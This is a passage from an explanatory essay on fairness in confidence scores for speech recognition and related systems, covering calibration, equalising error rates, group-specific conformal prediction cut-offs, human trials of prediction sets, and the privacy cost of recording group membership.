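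Speaker verification is closer to the criminal justice case, because a false match can implicate an innocent person. Someone whose accent makes this more likely has grounds to complain even if the scores are calibrated. But likelihood ratios can avoid the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, since their calibration doesn't depend on how common true matches are in each group. If a system tells speakers apart equally well in two accents, calibrated likelihood ratios can give both the same error rates.

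### The cost of equalising one rate

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a developer can sometimes keep calibration and equalise just one kind of error across groups, but only by making the scores less informative for one group. The paper also proves that, if the developer can't improve the underlying system, no method does better than choosing some of that group's outputs at random and replacing their scores with the group's overall accuracy. The scores stay calibrated because the choice is random.

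Suppose group A's right words have an average confidence of 0.95 and group B's have 0.90. By the equation above, wrong words average 0.45 in group A and 0.40 in group B. To equalise the averages for wrong words, the developer would give a random 12.5% of group B's words a confidence of 0.80. This raises the average for group B's wrong words to 0.45, but lowers the average for its right words to 0.89, further below group A's.

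Equalising the averages for right words instead would require giving all of group A's words the same score, 0.90. The scores would then be useless for finding group A's errors, and group B would gain nothing.

Pleiss and colleagues tested their method on three datasets. It made predictions of heart disease in middle-aged and older people only slightly worse, because the two groups' error rates were already nearly equal. In income data, equalising the share of high earners missed among men and women widened the gap in false alarms. With COMPAS, equalising false alarms was impossible, because even replacing every score for the better-served group would not have raised its false-alarm rate to match the other group's. They conclude that the most useful step in such a case is to improve predictions for the worse-served group, with more data or better information about each case.

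### Guaranteeing every group the same coverage

Some systems indicate uncertainty by giving a list of possible answers, called a *prediction set*, instead of a number. Developers usually build these sets with *conformal prediction*. They score each of a group of checked examples so that the score is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability, for instance by using 1 minus that probability. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For each new case, the set includes every answer that scores at or below the cut-off.

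On average, at least 90% of sets will contain the right answer, as long as new cases resemble the checked ones. This holds however poor the model is, though a poor model will need larger sets. (Researchers call the share of sets that contain the right answer *coverage*, which is unrelated to the share of outputs accepted without a human check. "Set coverage" avoids the confusion.)

The 90% guarantee, like a pooled calibration check, can hide a shortfall for one group. In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) proposed calculating a separate cut-off for each group, so that the guarantee holds for each. They tested this on predictions of how much medical care people use, which are ranges of values instead of lists. With one cut-off, the ranges contained the true value for 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people. With separate cut-offs, the figures were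 90.4% and 90.2%, but the average range was 15% wider for white people. Romano and colleagues accept that some readers will consider the difference in width unfair in itself, but reply that a wider range shows that the model predicts less well for that group, which may prompt somebody to improve it.

In *Fair Uncertainty Quantification for Depression Prediction*, Li and Zhou (2025) estimate depression from recordings of faces and voices. They caution that dividing people into groups leaves much less data for setting each cut-off. The guarantee still holds on average, but a cut-off based on few people may be much too high or too low.

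Equal set coverage can also conflict with other reasonable goals. One is equal coverage among people with the same true outcome, such as equally severe depression. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) finds that the two goals are generally incompatible.

### What people did with prediction sets

Equal set coverage doesn't ensure that people in each group benefit equally. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports randomised trials in which 600 people each made 50 judgements. One task was to identify which of eight emotions an actor was expressing in a speech recording. The other two were to identify someone's occupation from a photo or a short biography. Some participants got no help, while others saw prediction sets made with one cut-off for everyone, with a separate cut-off for each group, or with a chosen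 average size.

For each group, the researchers compared the odds of a correct judgement with and without the sets. They then divided the largest improvement by the smallest, so a ratio of 1 means the sets helped every group equally. The table compares the results for one cut-off with those for separate cut-offs.

| Task | Groups | Gap in set coverage | Gap in average set size | Ratio of benefits |
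|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in speech | Gender | 3.9 → 0.6 points | 0.07 → 0.71 | 1.01 → 1.28 |
| Occupation from biography | Gender | 2.7 → 0.0 points | 0.03 → 0.43 | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Occupation from photo | Age | 11.4 → 2.6 points | 0.75 → 3.16 | 1.26 → 1.51 |

Separate cut-offs for each group made set coverage more equal but the benefits less equal in all three tasks. In the speech task, sets made with one cut-off raised the odds of a correct judgement by 34% for women's voices and 36% for men's. With separate cut-offs, the figures were 43% and 12%. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size, because sets have to be larger to reach 90% coverage for a group on which the model performs worse, and a long list of answers doesn't help people much.

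They therefore recommend giving every group sets of the same average size. Their own results don't fully support this. In the biography task, the sets with a chosen average size differed by only 0.01 between women and men, but the ratio of benefits was 1.34, about the same as with separate cut-offs. The ratios are only descriptive, and some of the improvements behind them could be due to chance. With equal sizes, sets for a difficult group will also contain the right answer less often than the stated 90%, so users will trust them too much.

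Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, repeated the comparison with language models in place of people. Separate cut-offs again made benefits less equal in all three tasks, though the size of the effect was often very different from that in the human trials. In the speech task, one group benefited 79% more than the other, compared with 28% more in the human trial. Two of the researchers had worked on the original study, and no independent team appears to have repeated the human trials. Liu and colleagues prefer separate cut-offs for clusters of similar answers rather than for groups of people. In their tests, this approach balanced usefulness and equal benefits well.

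Average set size can mislead too. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that one group may have smaller sets on average only because more of its members are easy cases, even if its sets are larger than another group's for similar cases.

Whether a large set is a disadvantage depends on how it is used. Cresswell and colleagues' participants had to choose an answer themselves. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested heart disease screening in which patients were sent to a clinician if their set contained both possible answers. With one cut-off for everyone, set coverage was only about 82% for people aged 60 and over. A separate cut-off for this group raised coverage to 90%, but also raised the share sent to a clinician from 59% to 71%. The extra referrals may be worthwhile, because 44% of the single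 answers the model gave for this age group under the original cut-off were wrong. Similarly, a long list of candidate words could help a speaker if it leads a reviewer who knows the dialect to replay the recording, but not if the reviewer just guesses.

### Calibrated but still inaccurate

Critics can fairly object that a warning about a bad transcript is a poor substitute for an accurate one. Someone must still find time to correct the errors. Some failures also produce no word that could be given a confidence score. For example, Lin and colleagues describe systems that treat a long pause as the end of a turn and cut off people who pause mid-sentence for cognitive reasons.

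Calibration is still useful while developers work on accuracy, which may take many new recordings and a retrained model. Calibrated scores help a hospital or court estimate how much review a group's speech will need and decide whether to use the recogniser. An organisation that reports equal calibration should also publish each group's accuracy and review load, so that nobody mistakes equal calibration for equal service. Improving accuracy for the worse-served group reduces the conflict over error rates, which disappears when p is the same for both groups.

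### Recording who someone is

Another objection is that correcting confidence by group requires an organisation to ask about people's backgrounds or infer them from their voices. Someone who only wanted a transcript may then have their ethnicity or origin on file. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that the law sometimes bars decision makers from using such information. Liu and colleagues advise against separate cut-offs for protected groups because these cut-offs tend to widen the differences between groups in the size of their prediction sets.

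Romano and colleagues reply that ignoring a group doesn't prevent discrimination against it. They quote an example from criminal justice, where women are less likely to reoffend than men with similar records, so a score that ignores gender can overstate women's risk. Some places, including Wisconsin, therefore use separate tools for women and men. Accent is even harder to ignore, since Lin and colleagues point out that attempts to remove such traits from speech often make systems work less well. A recogniser can therefore still treat accents differently even if it never receives a group label.

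Much of the privacy loss is avoidable, because measuring a calibration gap doesn't require labels for every customer. A developer can recruit volunteers who agree to describe their dialect and have their recordings checked. Some corrections need labels only during development. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes one such method for prediction sets, taken from *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025).

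If a correction depends on a speaker's dialect, the developer could let speakers choose their dialect as a setting, as some recognisers already do with British English. People who prefer not to say would keep the pooled correction, which may be wrong for them.
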